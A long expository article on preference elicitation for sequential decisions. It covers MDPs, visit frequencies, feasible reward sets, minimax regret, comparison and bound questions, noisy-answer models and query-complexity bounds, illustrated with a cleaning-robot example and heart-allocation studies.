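# Preference elicitation for sequential decisions and the reward uncertainty it leaves

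## Sequential decisions with a partly known reward

Preference elicitation means asking a person questions to learn what they value, so that a system can make or recommend decisions for them. In a sequential decision, the system acts many times, and each action changes the situation in which it acts next, as when a robot cleans a flat one room at a time or a transplant network allocates donor hearts week after week. The system must then use the person's values to choose between whole courses of action. Answering questions takes time and effort, so the system must stop asking at some point, usually with only a rough estimate of those values. Reward uncertainty is the uncertainty that remains about them.

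Much of this uncertainty can be harmless. Boutilier pointed out in *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* (2002) that some outcomes cannot occur in the situation at hand, so their value to the user does not affect the choice. Other outcomes can occur but affect the quality of the decision so little that asking about them is not worth the effort. Separating the harmless uncertainty from the rest requires a model of the decision that explicitly treats the user's values as unknown.

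### Markov decision processes

The standard model is the Markov decision process (MDP), which has a finite set of states, or situations that can arise, and a finite set of actions. It specifies the probability of starting in each state and, for every state *s* and action *a*, the probability of each possible next state. For a household robot, a state might record which rooms are dirty, how full the battery is and whether anyone is asleep. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. If earlier history matters, the modeller has to include the relevant part of it in the state.

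A reward function *r* completes the model by giving each action in each state a number, *r*(*s*, *a*), that represents how much the user values it. Because the process may run forever, the sum of rewards could be infinite, so the usual model multiplies a reward at step *t* by γ^*t*, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35 percent of an immediate one. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in every state. Its value is the expected discounted sum of rewards, and an optimal policy has the highest value.

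Grand-Clément (2026) proves in the lecture notes *Robust Markov Decision Processes* that, when the reward function is known, some policy that takes one fixed action in each state does at least as well as every other policy. This includes policies that use the entire history or choose actions at random.

### Visit frequencies

As a function of the probabilities with which a policy picks its actions, value is an awkward object. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, with five states, it contains the probability of an action in the first state multiplied by the probability of an action in the second, and longer processes bring longer products. A change of variable removes them. For each pair of state and action, add up the discounted probabilities of being there:

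*f*(*s*, *a*) = Σₜ γ^*t* · Pr(state *s* and action *a* at step *t*)

These numbers are the policy's discounted visit frequencies (other names are occupancy measure and state-action frequencies). The expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations, so step *t* contributes γ^*t* times the sum, over all pairs, of *r*(*s*, *a*) times the probability of that pair at that step. Now gather the terms that share the same pair. The reward *r*(*s*, *a*) is a constant in all of them, and what multiplies it is exactly *f*(*s*, *a*). Hence

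value = Σ *r*(*s*, *a*) · *f*(*s*, *a*) = *r*·*f*

In another of Grand-Clément's examples, a process alternates between a start state and either a good state, with reward 1, or a bad one, with reward 0. Suppose the policy always takes an action that is certain to lead to the good state. With γ = 0.9, the discounted number of visits to the start state is 1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + … ≈ 5.26. The number for the good state is 0.9 times that, or about 4.74, so the policy's value is 4.74. If the user turns out to value the good state at 3, the policy's value becomes 14.21, which can be calculated from the same visit counts without simulating the process again.

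Visit frequencies obey a bookkeeping rule. The discounted visits to a state equal the probability of starting there plus γ times the flow that arrives from all other visits:

Σ_*a* *f*(*s*′, *a*) = *p*₀(*s*′) + γ Σ_*s*,*a* *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) · *f*(*s*, *a*)

Conversely, every non-negative *f* that satisfies this equation for all states belongs to some policy. Dividing *f*(*s*, *a*) by the sum of *f* over all actions in state *s* gives the probability that the policy takes action *a* there. Choosing a policy is therefore equivalent to choosing a point in a region with flat faces, whose corners are the policies that never randomise.

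The equations that define this region do not involve the reward function *r*, so the region stays the same when only *r* is uncertain. If the transition probabilities were uncertain, the region would change with them, which is why Grand-Clément uses visit frequencies for uncertain rewards but not for uncertain transitions. With only *r* varying, the value of a fixed policy is a linear function of *r*. A user with reward function *r* does at least as well under frequencies *f* as under frequencies *g* exactly when *r*·(*f* − *g*) ≥ 0, which is a single linear inequality in the unknown *r*.

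### Reward weights and a cleaning robot

A separate reward for every state and action is often more detail than the problem needs, so modellers commonly describe outcomes by a few features and take the reward to be a weighted sum of them. The reward weights, *r*, set how much each feature counts. Each policy can then be summarised by a short list of expected feature totals, *f*, and its value is *r*·*f*. Yang (2026), in *Lossless First-Action Menus for Linear-Reward Planning*, treats plans as points in feature space and shows that the plans at the corners of the cloud of points are enough to provide a best plan for every set of weights. In robotics, *Counterfactual Reasoning and Environment Design for Active Preference Learning* (2025) scores a robot's whole trajectory in the same way, so learning the reward function means learning the weights.

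A weighted sum may misrepresent a user's preferences, but Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, give a reason to assume one anyway. They prove that if one assumes only that more of each objective is never worse, even finding the outcome with the highest total utility for two people can require an amount of communication that grows exponentially with the number of objectives. They also compared the weighted sum with predictors built on large language models that had access to participants' written explanations, and none of the predictors was more accurate. These results are decent support for linear weights over outcomes such as waiting-list deaths and equity in heart allocation. They are little evidence about preferences with sharp thresholds, such as those of a user who tolerates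 any noise until it wakes the baby.

Suppose a cleaning robot is judged on two features, the minutes it saves the user and the noise it makes. Its value to the user is the minutes saved minus *w* times the units of noise, where *w* is an unknown weight between 0 and 2. The robot can follow one of three policies. Policy A saves 10 minutes and makes 10 units of noise, so it is worth 10 − 10*w*. Policy B saves 7 minutes and makes 4 units of noise, so it is worth 7 − 4*w*. Policy C saves 2 minutes and makes no noise, so it is worth 2 for any *w*.

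The weight on minutes is fixed at 1. This loses no generality because, as Zilberstein and colleagues note, multiplying all the weights by the same positive number doesn't change any preference. It also makes the numbers easier to interpret, since value is measured in minutes and the weight *w* is the number of saved minutes that one unit of noise cancels.

Setting 10 − 10*w* equal to 7 − 4*w* gives *w* = 0.5, and setting 7 − 4*w* equal to 2 gives *w* = 1.25. Policy A is therefore best below 0.5, B from 0.5 to 1.25, and C above 1.25.

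How much a wrong choice costs is a separate matter, and regret measures it. The regret of a policy is the value lost by following it instead of the best policy for the true reward function. With visit frequencies *f* and a known reward function *r*,

regret(*f*, *r*) = max_*g* *r*·*g* − *r*·*f*

where *g* ranges over the frequencies of all policies. Regret is never negative, and it is zero exactly when the policy is optimal for *r*. For the robot at three possible weights it works out as follows.

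| Policy | Value | *w* = 0.25 | *w* = 1 | *w* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 − 10*w* | 7.5 (regret 0) | 0 (regret 3) | −5 (regret 7) |
| B | 7 − 4*w* | 6 (regret 1.5) | 3 (regret 0) | 1 (regret 1) |
| C | 2 | 2 (regret 5.5) | 2 (regret 1) | 2 (regret 0) |

If the true weight is 1.5, both A and B are mistakes, but A costs the user seven minutes and B costs one.

### Why users cannot simply state the reward

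If *w* were known, the robot's problem would be solved. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan and Boutilier, 2012), which first appeared in 2009, gives three reasons why asking the user for the reward function outright works badly.

People find it very hard to turn "good" and "bad" into precise numbers. Decision analysts knew this long before anyone applied this knowledge to MDPs. *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation* (Chajewska, Koller and Parr, 2000) notes that different questioning techniques produce very different utilities for the same person, and that a significant share of respondents contradict themselves even after training.

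A reward function also requires many numbers, one for every action in every state. One of Regan and Boutilier's test problems has only two computer servers sharing three units of resource, yet its 90 states and 10 actions require 900 numbers. Using reward weights reduces this burden somewhat, but it requires the linearity assumption.

The remaining reason, which is specific to sequential decisions, is that people confuse the immediate reward of a state with its long-term value. A user may call the charging dock a good place for the robot to be, when it is good only because a full battery lets the robot clean later. If a designer then adds a reward for being at the dock, the cleaning is counted twice, and the best policy for the resulting reward function may be to sit at the dock all day. Regan and Boutilier's method addresses the demand for precision but not this confusion.

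### The feasible reward set

Users who cannot supply a number can often still supply a limit. An expert may know rough bounds in advance, and each answer from the user adds a constraint. So can observed behaviour, through inverse reinforcement learning, the inference of rewards from what someone does. The feasible reward set is the set of all reward functions consistent with what is known and with the answers so far. Regan and Boutilier write it as

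{*r* : *Cr* ≤ *d*}

where each row of the matrix *C*, with its entry in *d*, is one linear inequality. A bounded region of this kind, cut out by finitely many linear inequalities, is a polytope. With nothing but an upper and a lower bound on each reward, it is a box. An inequality such as *r*·(*f* − *g*) ≥ 0, which a preference between two policies supplies, can slice through the box at an angle. For the robot the polytope is just the interval from 0 to 2. If the user says that *w* is at least 1, it shrinks to the interval from 1 to 2, and policy A is no longer best anywhere in it.

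Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, build a set of possible reward functions from demonstrations by imperfect people. Each demonstrator adds the constraint that their behaviour falls short of optimal by no more than a declared amount, so the set never grows as demonstrators are added. The paper's guarantees assume that the declared amounts are right. If one is too small, the constraint can exclude the true reward function, and later constraints cannot restore it. A mistaken answer to a preference question can also exclude the true reward function if the system treats the answer as certain.

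An imprecise-reward MDP replaces the single reward function of an MDP with a feasible reward set. The states, actions, transition probabilities and discount factor are unchanged. Regan and Boutilier treat only the reward as uncertain because a system's dynamics are often stable and can be learned from data, while rewards differ from user to user and no sensor can observe them.

Such a model generally has no single optimal policy. On the full interval, each of the robot's three policies is best for some *w*. *Robust Policy Computation in Reward-Uncertain MDPs Using Nondominated Policies* (Regan and Boutilier, 2010) illustrates the general case for a reward with one unknown. Each policy's value, plotted against the unknown, is a straight line, and the best attainable value follows the highest line at each point, forming a convex curve made of straight pieces. For the robot, this curve bends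 at 0.5 and at 1.25. If the user's answers narrow the interval to 1.3–2, the exact weight is still unknown, but C is best throughout, so more questions about *w* would not change the choice. With an interval of 1–2, the system must either ask again or adopt a rule for choosing between B and C, such as minimax regret, which picks the policy whose largest possible regret is smallest.

### From decision analysis to imprecise-reward MDPs

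Interviewing people about their utilities is a practice that comes from decision analysis, which applied the mathematical theory of choice under uncertainty to real decisions. In his memoir *Decision Analysis*, Raiffa (2002), one of the field's founders, traces his route to it through von Neumann and Morgenstern's game theory, Wald's statistical decision theory and Savage's 1954 book on subjective probability. Raiffa began teaching a graduate course in decision analysis at Harvard in 1964, and Ronald Howard of Stanford independently chose the same name. That summer, at the RAND Corporation, Raiffa found that analysts often gave too little attention to competing objectives and so optimised the wrong thing. His work on the problem, much of it with his student Ralph Keeney, grew into multi-attribute utility theory, the study of how to score outcomes that are good in some respects and bad in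 others. Their book appeared in 1976. In *Parameter Imprecision in Finite State, Finite Action Dynamic Programs*, White and El-Deib (1986) considered an MDP whose rewards depend on a parameter known only to lie in a set, and gave procedures for finding every strategy that is optimal for some value of it. In their model, the decision maker learns nothing more about the parameter once the process has begun.

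Around 2000, researchers began choosing questions by how much the answers would improve the decision. Chajewska and colleagues treated a user's utilities as random quantities, with a prior distribution estimated from other people's answers. Their program computes the best strategy so far, asks the question whose answer should improve it most, and stops when the expected loss is small enough. They tested it on decisions about prenatal diagnosis, with 108 possible outcomes and the recorded utilities of 51 women. At the looser of two stopping thresholds, it needed an average of 2.3 to 3.9 questions, depending on the mother's age, though the worst case took 16. Boutilier found that a program looking only one question ahead assigns no value to asking when no single answer could change the decision, even if two answers together would. He instead treated the questioning itself as a sequential decision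 problem, with the user's utility function as the hidden state. Wang and Boutilier chose questions to reduce minimax regret instead of expected loss. In 2009, Regan and Boutilier applied this approach to MDPs with imprecise rewards, where each answer narrows the feasible reward set and the system then recomputes its policy.

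## What an answer says about the reward

How much an answer narrows the feasible reward set depends on the question. In a bound question, the system asks whether one reward or weight is at least a given number. In a comparison question, it asks which of two outcomes, trajectories or policies the user prefers. An exact answer to either adds one linear inequality. The question corresponds to a flat surface through the polytope of feasible rewards, and the system discards the side that the answer rules out.

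### Bound questions and the standard gamble

In an MDP, a bound question has the form "Is *r*(*s*, *a*) at least *b*?", and a yes adds the inequality *r*(*s*, *a*) ≥ *b*. This inequality involves a single reward, so it cuts the box defined by the initial bounds parallel to one of its faces. If the cleaning robot's user answers yes to "Is *w* at least 0.5?" and the answer is exact, the interval for *w* shrinks from [0, 2] to [0.5, 2].

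A user can't meaningfully answer yes or no to "Is this reward at least 0.7?" unless they know what scale the number is on. Decision analysts fix the scale with the standard gamble, a choice between a sure outcome and a lottery between the best and the worst outcome. Braziunas and Boutilier (2007), in *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities*, give the best outcome a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0, so a lottery that yields the best with probability *p* and the worst otherwise has an expected utility of *p*. In the traditional interview, the user names the *p* at which they are indifferent between the lottery and the sure outcome *x*, and that *p* is the utility of *x*. In Braziunas and Boutilier's bound question, the system sets *p* and the user says which they prefer. Choosing *x* means *u*(*x*) ≥ *p*. On a reward scale from *r*_min to *r*_max, it means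 that the reward is at least *r*_min + *p*(*r*_max − *r*_min).

The robot could ask about *w* in this way without mentioning it. Suppose it offers a choice between a clean that certainly saves 10 minutes but makes 4 units of noise, and a lottery with an 80 percent chance of saving 10 minutes and a 20 percent chance of saving nothing, with no noise either way. The sure outcome is worth 10 − 4*w* and the lottery is worth 8, so a user who takes the lottery has a *w* of at least 0.5. But the user has to think about risk. Someone who dislikes gambling with their time might take the sure outcome even at *w* = 0.6, where it is worth only 7.6, and the system would wrongly conclude that *w* is below 0.5.

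Outcomes with many attributes are also hard to judge, since people struggle to consider more than five or six attributes at once. Braziunas and Boutilier therefore ask mostly local questions, which vary a few attributes and hold the rest at reference levels. They assume that utility is a sum of terms, each depending on a small group of attributes. Local answers determine the values within a group, but a few questions about complete outcomes are still needed to put the groups on a common scale. For these, they think comparisons are usually much easier to answer than questions about bounds on utility.

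### Comparing outcomes, histories and policies

A user can answer a comparison question without giving a number or considering a lottery. The answer to "Would you give up half a minute of saved time to avoid one unit of noise?" shows whether *w* is at least 0.5, as the bound question does. In general, if the user prefers an outcome with features *x* to one with features *y*, the answer adds the constraint *r*·(*x* − *y*) ≥ 0.

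If the system only compares individual rewards, however, it learns their order but not their sizes, and the order alone may not determine the best policy. Weng (2011), in *Markov Decision Processes with Ordinal Rewards*, gives an example with two states and a discount factor of 0.5. In state 1, action *a* earns a small reward and stays there. Action *b* earns a big reward but leads half the time to state 2, where the only action earns nothing and leads back. If the big reward is 2 and the small one is 1, always choosing *b* in state 1 is worth 3.2 and always choosing *a* is worth 2. If the rewards are 10 and 9, *b* is worth 16 and *a* is worth 18. In general, *b* is better only when the big reward is more than 1.25 times the small one.

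Comparing longer stretches of behaviour can reveal such ratios. Weng describes a history by how often each reward occurs in it, discounting later occurrences, so that its value is the sum of each count *N*ₖ times the reward *r*ₖ. A preference for one history over another then adds

Σₖ (*N*ₖ − *N*′ₖ) · *r*ₖ ≥ 0

In the two-state example, one history consists of taking *b* once, landing in state 2, returning, and then taking *a* forever. This history is worth the big reward plus half the small one, while taking *a* from the start is worth twice the small reward. If the user prefers the first history, the big reward is at least 1.5 times the small one, which is enough to show that *b* is the better choice.

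Comparing whole policies gives the same kind of inequality, but with expected totals instead of the totals of one history. The method in *Eliciting User Preferences for Personalized Multi-Objective Decision Making through Comparative Feedback* (Shao, Cohen and colleagues, 2023) is based on such comparisons. For the robot, each comparison cuts the interval at the weight where the two policies are equally good: 0.5 for A and B, 0.8 for A and C, and 1.25 for B and C. Comparing these three policies can't cut the interval anywhere else, whereas a bound question can use any number. Zilberstein and colleagues avoid this limit by letting users compare hypothetical outcomes that no current policy has to achieve.

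To compare policies, a user must picture what each one does over months or years. For heart allocation, Zilberstein and colleagues show two columns of yearly totals in familiar units and state the differences, such as 692 fewer deaths a year on the waiting list. They argue that earlier studies of organ allocation confused means with ends by asking which of two patients should receive an organ, or which patient attribute matters more. A respondent can't easily tell how a rule for ranking patients will affect deaths across the whole system, whereas an optimiser can calculate this once it is given a weight for each outcome. The argument is convincing for people who care only about results, but someone who objects to a way of choosing patients regardless of its results cannot express that objection by comparing totals.

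### Why single trajectories may fail to rank policies

Showing the user one trajectory from each policy would be easier, but Shao and colleagues point out that the user's answers may not reveal which policy they prefer. For example, one policy may produce good and bad trajectories at random, while another always produces mediocre ones. The user could rank good above mediocre and mediocre above bad whichever policy they preferred.

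*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) proves that this problem can arise, using an example in which an agent makes a single decision. The safe action earns 0, and the risky action wins a prize half the time and loses 10 otherwise. With a prize of 11, the risky action is worth 0.5 on average, so it is the better choice. With a prize of 9, it is worth −0.5, and the safe action is better. In both cases, a user who compares trajectories by their reward prefers winning to playing safe and playing safe to losing. Even if the user answered every possible question of this kind without error, the system still could not determine which action to take.

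The system has to let the user compare the safe outcome with the gamble itself. A preference for the gamble adds the missing inequality, that the prize is at least 10. This is a standard gamble with the safe outcome in the middle. It works because preferences between lotteries give information about how far apart outcomes are, while preferences between sure outcomes only rank them. To make such questions readable, Shao and colleagues can show each policy as a small set of trajectories with their probabilities.

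### Immediate reward and long-term value

Many systems ask users to compare short clips of behaviour, which end before all the consequences have played out. The usual assumption is that people judge each clip by the sum of its rewards, known as the partial return. Knox and colleagues give an example in which this seems wrong. In one clip, a car races towards a brick wall but hasn't hit it when the clip ends. In the other, a car escapes a crash with only a scrape. Only the second car has lost any reward, but most people would presumably prefer the second clip.

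Knox and colleagues propose that people instead judge a clip by its regret, the value lost through the decisions in it. When actions have certain results, this is

regret of a clip = *V*\*(start) − (sum of rewards + *V*\*(end))

where *V*\* is the value of behaving optimally from a given state onwards. They taught people the rewards in a simple delivery game, expressed as dollars, and collected 1,812 comparisons of clips from 50 of them. Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, people tended to prefer the clip that did more to improve the van's prospects. A model based on regret also predicted the answers better. Its average prediction error, measured by cross-entropy, was 0.57, against 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for guessing at random. The improvement is modest, but it is good evidence that people look past the end of a clip.

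A user may prefer a clip that ends at the charging dock to one that ends with a nearly flat battery because there is more cleaning to do. If the system concludes that docking has the higher immediate reward, it may exclude the true reward function from the feasible set even though the user made no mistake. The correct inequality includes *V*\* at the end of each clip, and *V*\* depends on the unknown rewards. Since the best way to continue can differ from one reward function to another, the boundary of this constraint can bend, and the remaining set need not be a single polytope.

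Treating answers based on regret as if they were about partial return is sometimes harmless. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) shows that a system that does this learns an approximation of each action's advantage, which is zero for the best action in a state and negative for the others, by the amount of value they lose. If the system learned the advantages exactly and used them as rewards, it would still find the right policies, because the best possible total from any state would be zero and only the best actions would achieve it. But when advantages are estimated, the best action in some state may have a value slightly above zero. If a loop of such actions has a positive total, repeating it forever can look better than finishing the task. Advantages also depend on the transition probabilities, so a robot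 that learned them in one flat could not simply reuse them in another.

It is safer to have the user compare things that include the future. Knox and colleagues note that, when actions have deterministic results, regret and partial return give the same answers for trajectories that begin in the same state and run until the task ends. Totals for whole policies also include the future. A bound question about the reward of a single state is much more likely to cause the confusion, because the user has to imagine being in that state and ignore everything that follows.

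Changing the wording of the question helps less. In a 2025 paper on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues varied the question in the same delivery game. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" moved answers slightly towards partial return. Asking which path reflects better decision-making had no statistically significant effect. Teaching people to calculate either partial return or regret worked well within the game, but in a new game only the training in partial return still had a significant effect. The researchers suspect that calculating regret while learning a new game was too tiring. With only nine or ten people in each group, these experiments can't rule out moderate effects of wording.

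One theoretical advantage of asking a user to judge the quality of decisions is that single trajectories then reveal the better policy. In the example of the risky action, such a user prefers even a losing gamble to playing safe when the prize is 11, and prefers playing safe when it is 9. But the user must already have worked out which action is best, which is the calculation the system was meant to do for them.

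### Close calls and wrong answers

All the inequalities so far assume exact answers. People are least reliable when two options are nearly equal, so some systems let them report a near tie. The interface of Zilberstein and colleagues has a "too close to call" button. In their analysis of imperfect answers, they take this response to mean that the two values differ by at most a margin δ. They also loosen the inequalities from other answers by the same margin. A preference for *x* over *y* then adds *r*·(*x* − *y*) ≥ −δ, which allows for the user having chosen an option that is worse by up to δ.

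Suppose the robot's user compares A with B and the margin is 0.6 minutes. B is worth 6*w* − 3 minutes more than A, so choosing B means that *w* is at least 0.4, and "too close to call" means that *w* is between 0.4 and 0.6. The same margin gives a wider range when the two options differ less in noise. For B and C, "too close to call" would only narrow *w* to between 1.1 and 1.4.

Shao and colleagues assume a more reliable user, who expresses a preference only when the difference exceeds a threshold ε and otherwise calls the two policies indistinguishable. If ε is 0.6 minutes, choosing B means that *w* is above 0.6. The same choice gives a lower limit of only 0.4 under the other assumption. The designer has to decide whether to trust a choice more because the user could have declined to make it, or still allow a margin for error.

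A margin protects only against small errors. Zilberstein and colleagues guarantee that the true weights stay in the set if every answer is consistent with those weights to within δ. If a single answer is off by more, the set can exclude the true weights. Adam and Destercke (2022) point out in *Repair preference elicitation* that further questions don't bring them back, because each one only refines the set that the wrong answer left. Suppose the robot's true weight is 0.1 and the user mistakenly says that it is at least 0.5. Correct answers to later questions will shrink the interval toward 0.5, and its estimate will look precise. The system will then settle on policy B, which is worth 6.6 minutes to this user, instead of A, which is worth 9.

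The contradiction usually won't produce an empty set if the system chooses its questions efficiently. An informative question splits the current set, so either answer leaves part of it. The set can become empty only if the system asks a question that earlier answers have already settled, such as whether *w* is at least 0.3, or if it fixed its questions in advance. Asking a few redundant questions can therefore help detect errors, but it takes more of the user's time.

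Adam and Destercke suggest asking the user how confident they are in each answer, then marking down the reward functions that contradict the answer instead of deleting them. If the user says with confidence 0.9 that *w* is at least 0.5, weights below 0.5 get a "possibility" of 0.1 and the rest keep a possibility of 1. Later answers can bring the lower weights back into consideration, and strong conflicts between answers become visible.

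### The Bradley–Terry model and the posterior

Another way to allow for error is to specify how likely each answer is under each reward function. The most common choice is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance of choosing an option grows with its advantage in reward:

Pr(choose *x* over *y*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β · *r*·(*x* − *y*)))

The number β describes how reliable the user is. At β = 0 the answers are coin flips, and as β grows they approach exact answers. With β = 1 and rewards in minutes, a user with *w* = 0.5 chooses B over A half the time, since the two are equally good. At *w* = 0.75, where B is better by 1.5 minutes, the user chooses it 82 percent of the time, and at *w* = 1, 95 percent. Knox and colleagues note that multiplying all rewards by a constant has the same effect as changing β. A system can therefore set β to 1 if the scale of the rewards doesn't matter. The robot's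 rewards are measured in minutes, which fixes their scale, so someone has to estimate β separately.

Under this model, the frequency of a user's mistakes can distinguish a prize of 9 from a prize of 11, which exact comparisons of single trajectories could not do. At β = 1, a user would mistakenly choose playing safe over winning in about one of every 8,100 answers if the prize is 9 and one of every 60,000 if it is 11, so no realistic number of questions would reveal the difference. At β = 0.1, the mistakes occur 29 and 25 percent of the time, respectively, and about a thousand repetitions could separate the two. Even then, the conclusion holds only if people's errors follow the assumed curve, including its exact steepness.

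With such an error model, a system can maintain a posterior, a probability distribution over reward functions that it updates after each answer. By Bayes' rule, it multiplies the prior probability of each reward function by the chance that a user with that reward function would give the observed answer, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

For the robot, take a uniform prior on *w* between 0 and 2 and a simpler error model, in which any answer is wrong 10 percent of the time. Before the question, the probability that *w* is at least 0.5 is 0.75 and the mean of *w* is 1. The chance of hearing yes to "Is *w* at least 0.5?" is 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.70. After a yes, the probability that *w* is at least 0.5 is

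0.9 × 0.75 / 0.70 ≈ 0.964

The distribution stays uniform within each part of the interval, with a mean of 1.25 above 0.5 and 0.25 below it. The new mean is 0.964 × 1.25 + 0.036 × 0.25 ≈ 1.21. If the answer had been exact, the mean would be 1.25 and no probability would remain below 0.5.

The error model affects the result. If the user chooses B over A, which makes the same cut, and the system applies the Bradley–Terry model with β = 1, the probability that *w* is at least 0.5 rises only to 0.93, because errors are common near 0.5. The mean rises slightly further, to 1.23, because larger weights make the choice of B more likely.

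A posterior can handle contradictory answers without special treatment. If the user answers yes and then no to the same question, the two updates cancel and the probability returns to 0.75, whereas a polytope built from the two answers would be empty. Two yeses raise the probability to 0.996. This calculation assumes that errors are independent, but someone who misunderstood the question the first time will probably misunderstand it again, and then the second yes adds much less than calculated. Similarly, if a user keeps judging states by their long-term value, more answers of the same kind only make the system more confident in the wrong rewards.

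If the error model gives every answer some chance under every reward function, no answer can rule out all the reward functions. But the prior can exclude the true one. If the robot's user has a *w* of 2.5, which the prior excludes, no number of answers will give that value any probability. *Possibilistic preference elicitation by minimax regret* (Adam and Destercke, 2021) describes a trade-off in which sets give strong guarantees under very strong assumptions, while probabilities accommodate uncertain answers but lose those guarantees and need a more detailed model. Zilberstein and colleagues add that Bayesian methods can require heavy computation and that their performance depends on the prior, the error model and the approximations used. A set is the better choice when the designer can defend a margin that covers nearly every answer and a worst-case guarantee is worth having. If occasional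 answers are wrong by an amount that nobody can bound, even a rough error rate is safer than treating every answer as certain.

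## Why finitely many answers leave a set of reward functions

Even if the user never makes a mistake, the system remains uncertain about the reward function. More answers would reduce this uncertainty, but even unlimited answers would not eliminate it, because different reward functions can imply the same answer to every question the system asks. It is also possible that no single reward function describes the user.

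### Counting questions

A yes/no question has two possible answers, so *k* questions can produce at most 2^*k* different sequences of answers, and the system can distinguish at most that many cases. To place the robot's *w* in an interval no wider than 0.01, it must distinguish at least 200 intervals between 0 and 2. Seven questions can distinguish at most 128 cases and eight can distinguish 256, so the system needs at least eight. Eight are enough if each question halves the interval, starting with whether *w* is at least 1. The final interval is then about 0.008 wide. Eight more questions would shrink it to about 0.00003, but no finite number would shrink it to a point.

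Zilberstein and colleagues extend this argument to *d* weights that add up to 1. They choose a collection of weight vectors in which any two give some outcome values that differ by more than 2ε. Since *d* − 1 of the weights can vary freely, the collection can contain on the order of (1/ε)^(*d*−1) vectors. Each question has three possible answers, including a tie, so *Q* questions produce at most 3^*Q* sequences of answers. If the collection is larger than that, two of its vectors must lead to the same sequence, and the system returns the same estimate for both. That estimate can't be within ε of both, since they are more than 2ε apart. A system that guarantees an error of at most ε therefore needs at least on the order of *d*·log(1/ε) questions.

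Because of the logarithm, extra precision takes fairly few extra questions. With six weights, each halving of ε adds about three questions to this minimum, or five if the user never reports a tie. Exact ties are rare, so five is the more realistic figure.

This lower bound applies to every method, but a particular method may need many more questions. Zilberstein and colleagues prove an upper bound for iterative sieving, a method they adapted from work by Cohen-Addad and colleagues. It starts with a fine grid of hypothetical outcomes whose feature vectors all have length 1. If the user's weights are also scaled to length 1, the outcome they like best is the one whose features equal the weights. Their favourite grid point therefore approximates the weights.

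In each round, the system draws a random sample of the remaining grid points and sorts them by asking the user to compare pairs. Each neighbouring pair in the sorted list gives an inequality, *r*·(*x*ᵢ − *x*ᵢ₊₁) ≥ 0. Suppose *y* is the best outcome in the sample and *x* is an outcome outside it. If *y* − *x* is a sum of non-negative multiples of the differences between neighbours, *x* can't be better than *y*, and the system discards *x* without asking the user about it. On average, a round eliminates at least half of the remaining points.

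The grid has on the order of (1/ε)^*d* points, so about *d*·log(1/ε) rounds are enough. The sample in each round also has on the order of *d*·log(1/ε) points, and sorting *n* items takes on the order of *n*·log *n* comparisons. Multiplying the two gives an expected number of questions of at most the order of

*d*² · log²(1/ε) · log(*d*·log(1/ε))

This is well above the minimum. Zilberstein and colleagues note that an earlier algorithm by Ge and colleagues needs only on the order of *d*·log(*d*/ε) questions, which is close to the best possible. In simulations with six weights, sieving alone took more than 100 questions at high precision. Repeatedly cutting the remaining polytope near its centre took at most about 50, but has no advance guarantee. Zilberstein and colleagues combined the two methods, making cuts first and then sieving. The combination needed about as many questions as Ge and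 colleagues' algorithm, and its error was 30 percent smaller when the simulated users made mistakes. In a later study by Zilberstein and colleagues, people needed about 40 questions each.

All these figures depend on the weights being linear. If we assume only that more is never worse, the number of questions needed grows exponentially with the number of objectives. The growth comes from outcomes that are equally good on exactly half of the objectives and score zero on the rest. There are 20 of these for six objectives and 184,756 for twenty. None of them is at least as good as another on every objective, so a user could approve of any combination of them and reject the others, and learning the user's opinion of one gives no information about the rest.

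Suppose two people have such opinions and the system must find an outcome both approve of, if there is one. This is equivalent to set disjointness, a standard problem in communication theory. Solving it requires a number of bits proportional to the number of outcomes, and a question with three possible answers provides at most 1.6 bits. Nobody's preferences are likely to be this arbitrary, so the result is a poor predictor of how many questions a real user would need.

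### Recovering weights from comparisons of policies

The counting argument doesn't cover how to turn comparisons into weights when only policies that are possible in the MDP can be compared. A comparison shows which of two policies is better but not by how much. Shao and colleagues get around this by adding a policy whose value is known to be zero, such as doing nothing.

The system first computes, for each of *k* objectives, the policy that does best on that objective alone. It asks the user to compare these policies and uses the preferred one as a benchmark. It then adds more policies without asking further questions. Each time, it finds a direction at right angles to the expected totals of the policies it already has, and adds a policy whose totals extend far in that direction. It stops when no policy adds a new direction. It can then calculate the totals of any other policy by combining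 the totals of these basis policies.

Next, the system finds out how the value of each basis policy compares with that of the benchmark. A policy that follows the benchmark with probability *q* and otherwise does nothing is worth *q* times as much as the benchmark. The system adjusts *q* by repeated halving until the user can't distinguish this mixture from the other basis policy. (If the other policy is the more valuable one, the system mixes that with doing nothing instead.)

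For the cleaning robot, take policy B as the benchmark and policy C as the other basis policy. To a user with *w* = 0.5, B is worth 5 minutes and C is worth 2, so the user is indifferent at *q* = 0.4. The system doesn't know *w*, but it knows that

2 = 0.4 × (7 − 4*w*)

and solving this gives *w* = 0.5. In general, *d* basis policies give *d* − 1 such equations. Fixing the overall scale supplies one more, which is enough to determine the weights as far as they affect any policy's value. The system then computes the best policy for those weights. The whole procedure takes on the order of *k*·log(*k*/ε) comparisons, where ε is now the smallest difference in value that the user can notice.

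The user sees each policy as a few trajectories with their probabilities. One route to the airport might take 40 minutes nine times out of ten and three hours otherwise, while the subway always takes an hour. By Carathéodory's theorem, any average of points in *k* dimensions is also an average of at most *k* + 1 of those points. So *k* + 1 trajectories can match the policy's expected totals exactly, and three would be enough for the robot. Listing every possible trajectory to choose them could take exponentially long. The algorithm instead starts with one-step trajectories and reduces them to *k* + 1, then repeatedly extends each by a step and reduces them again until they reach full length.

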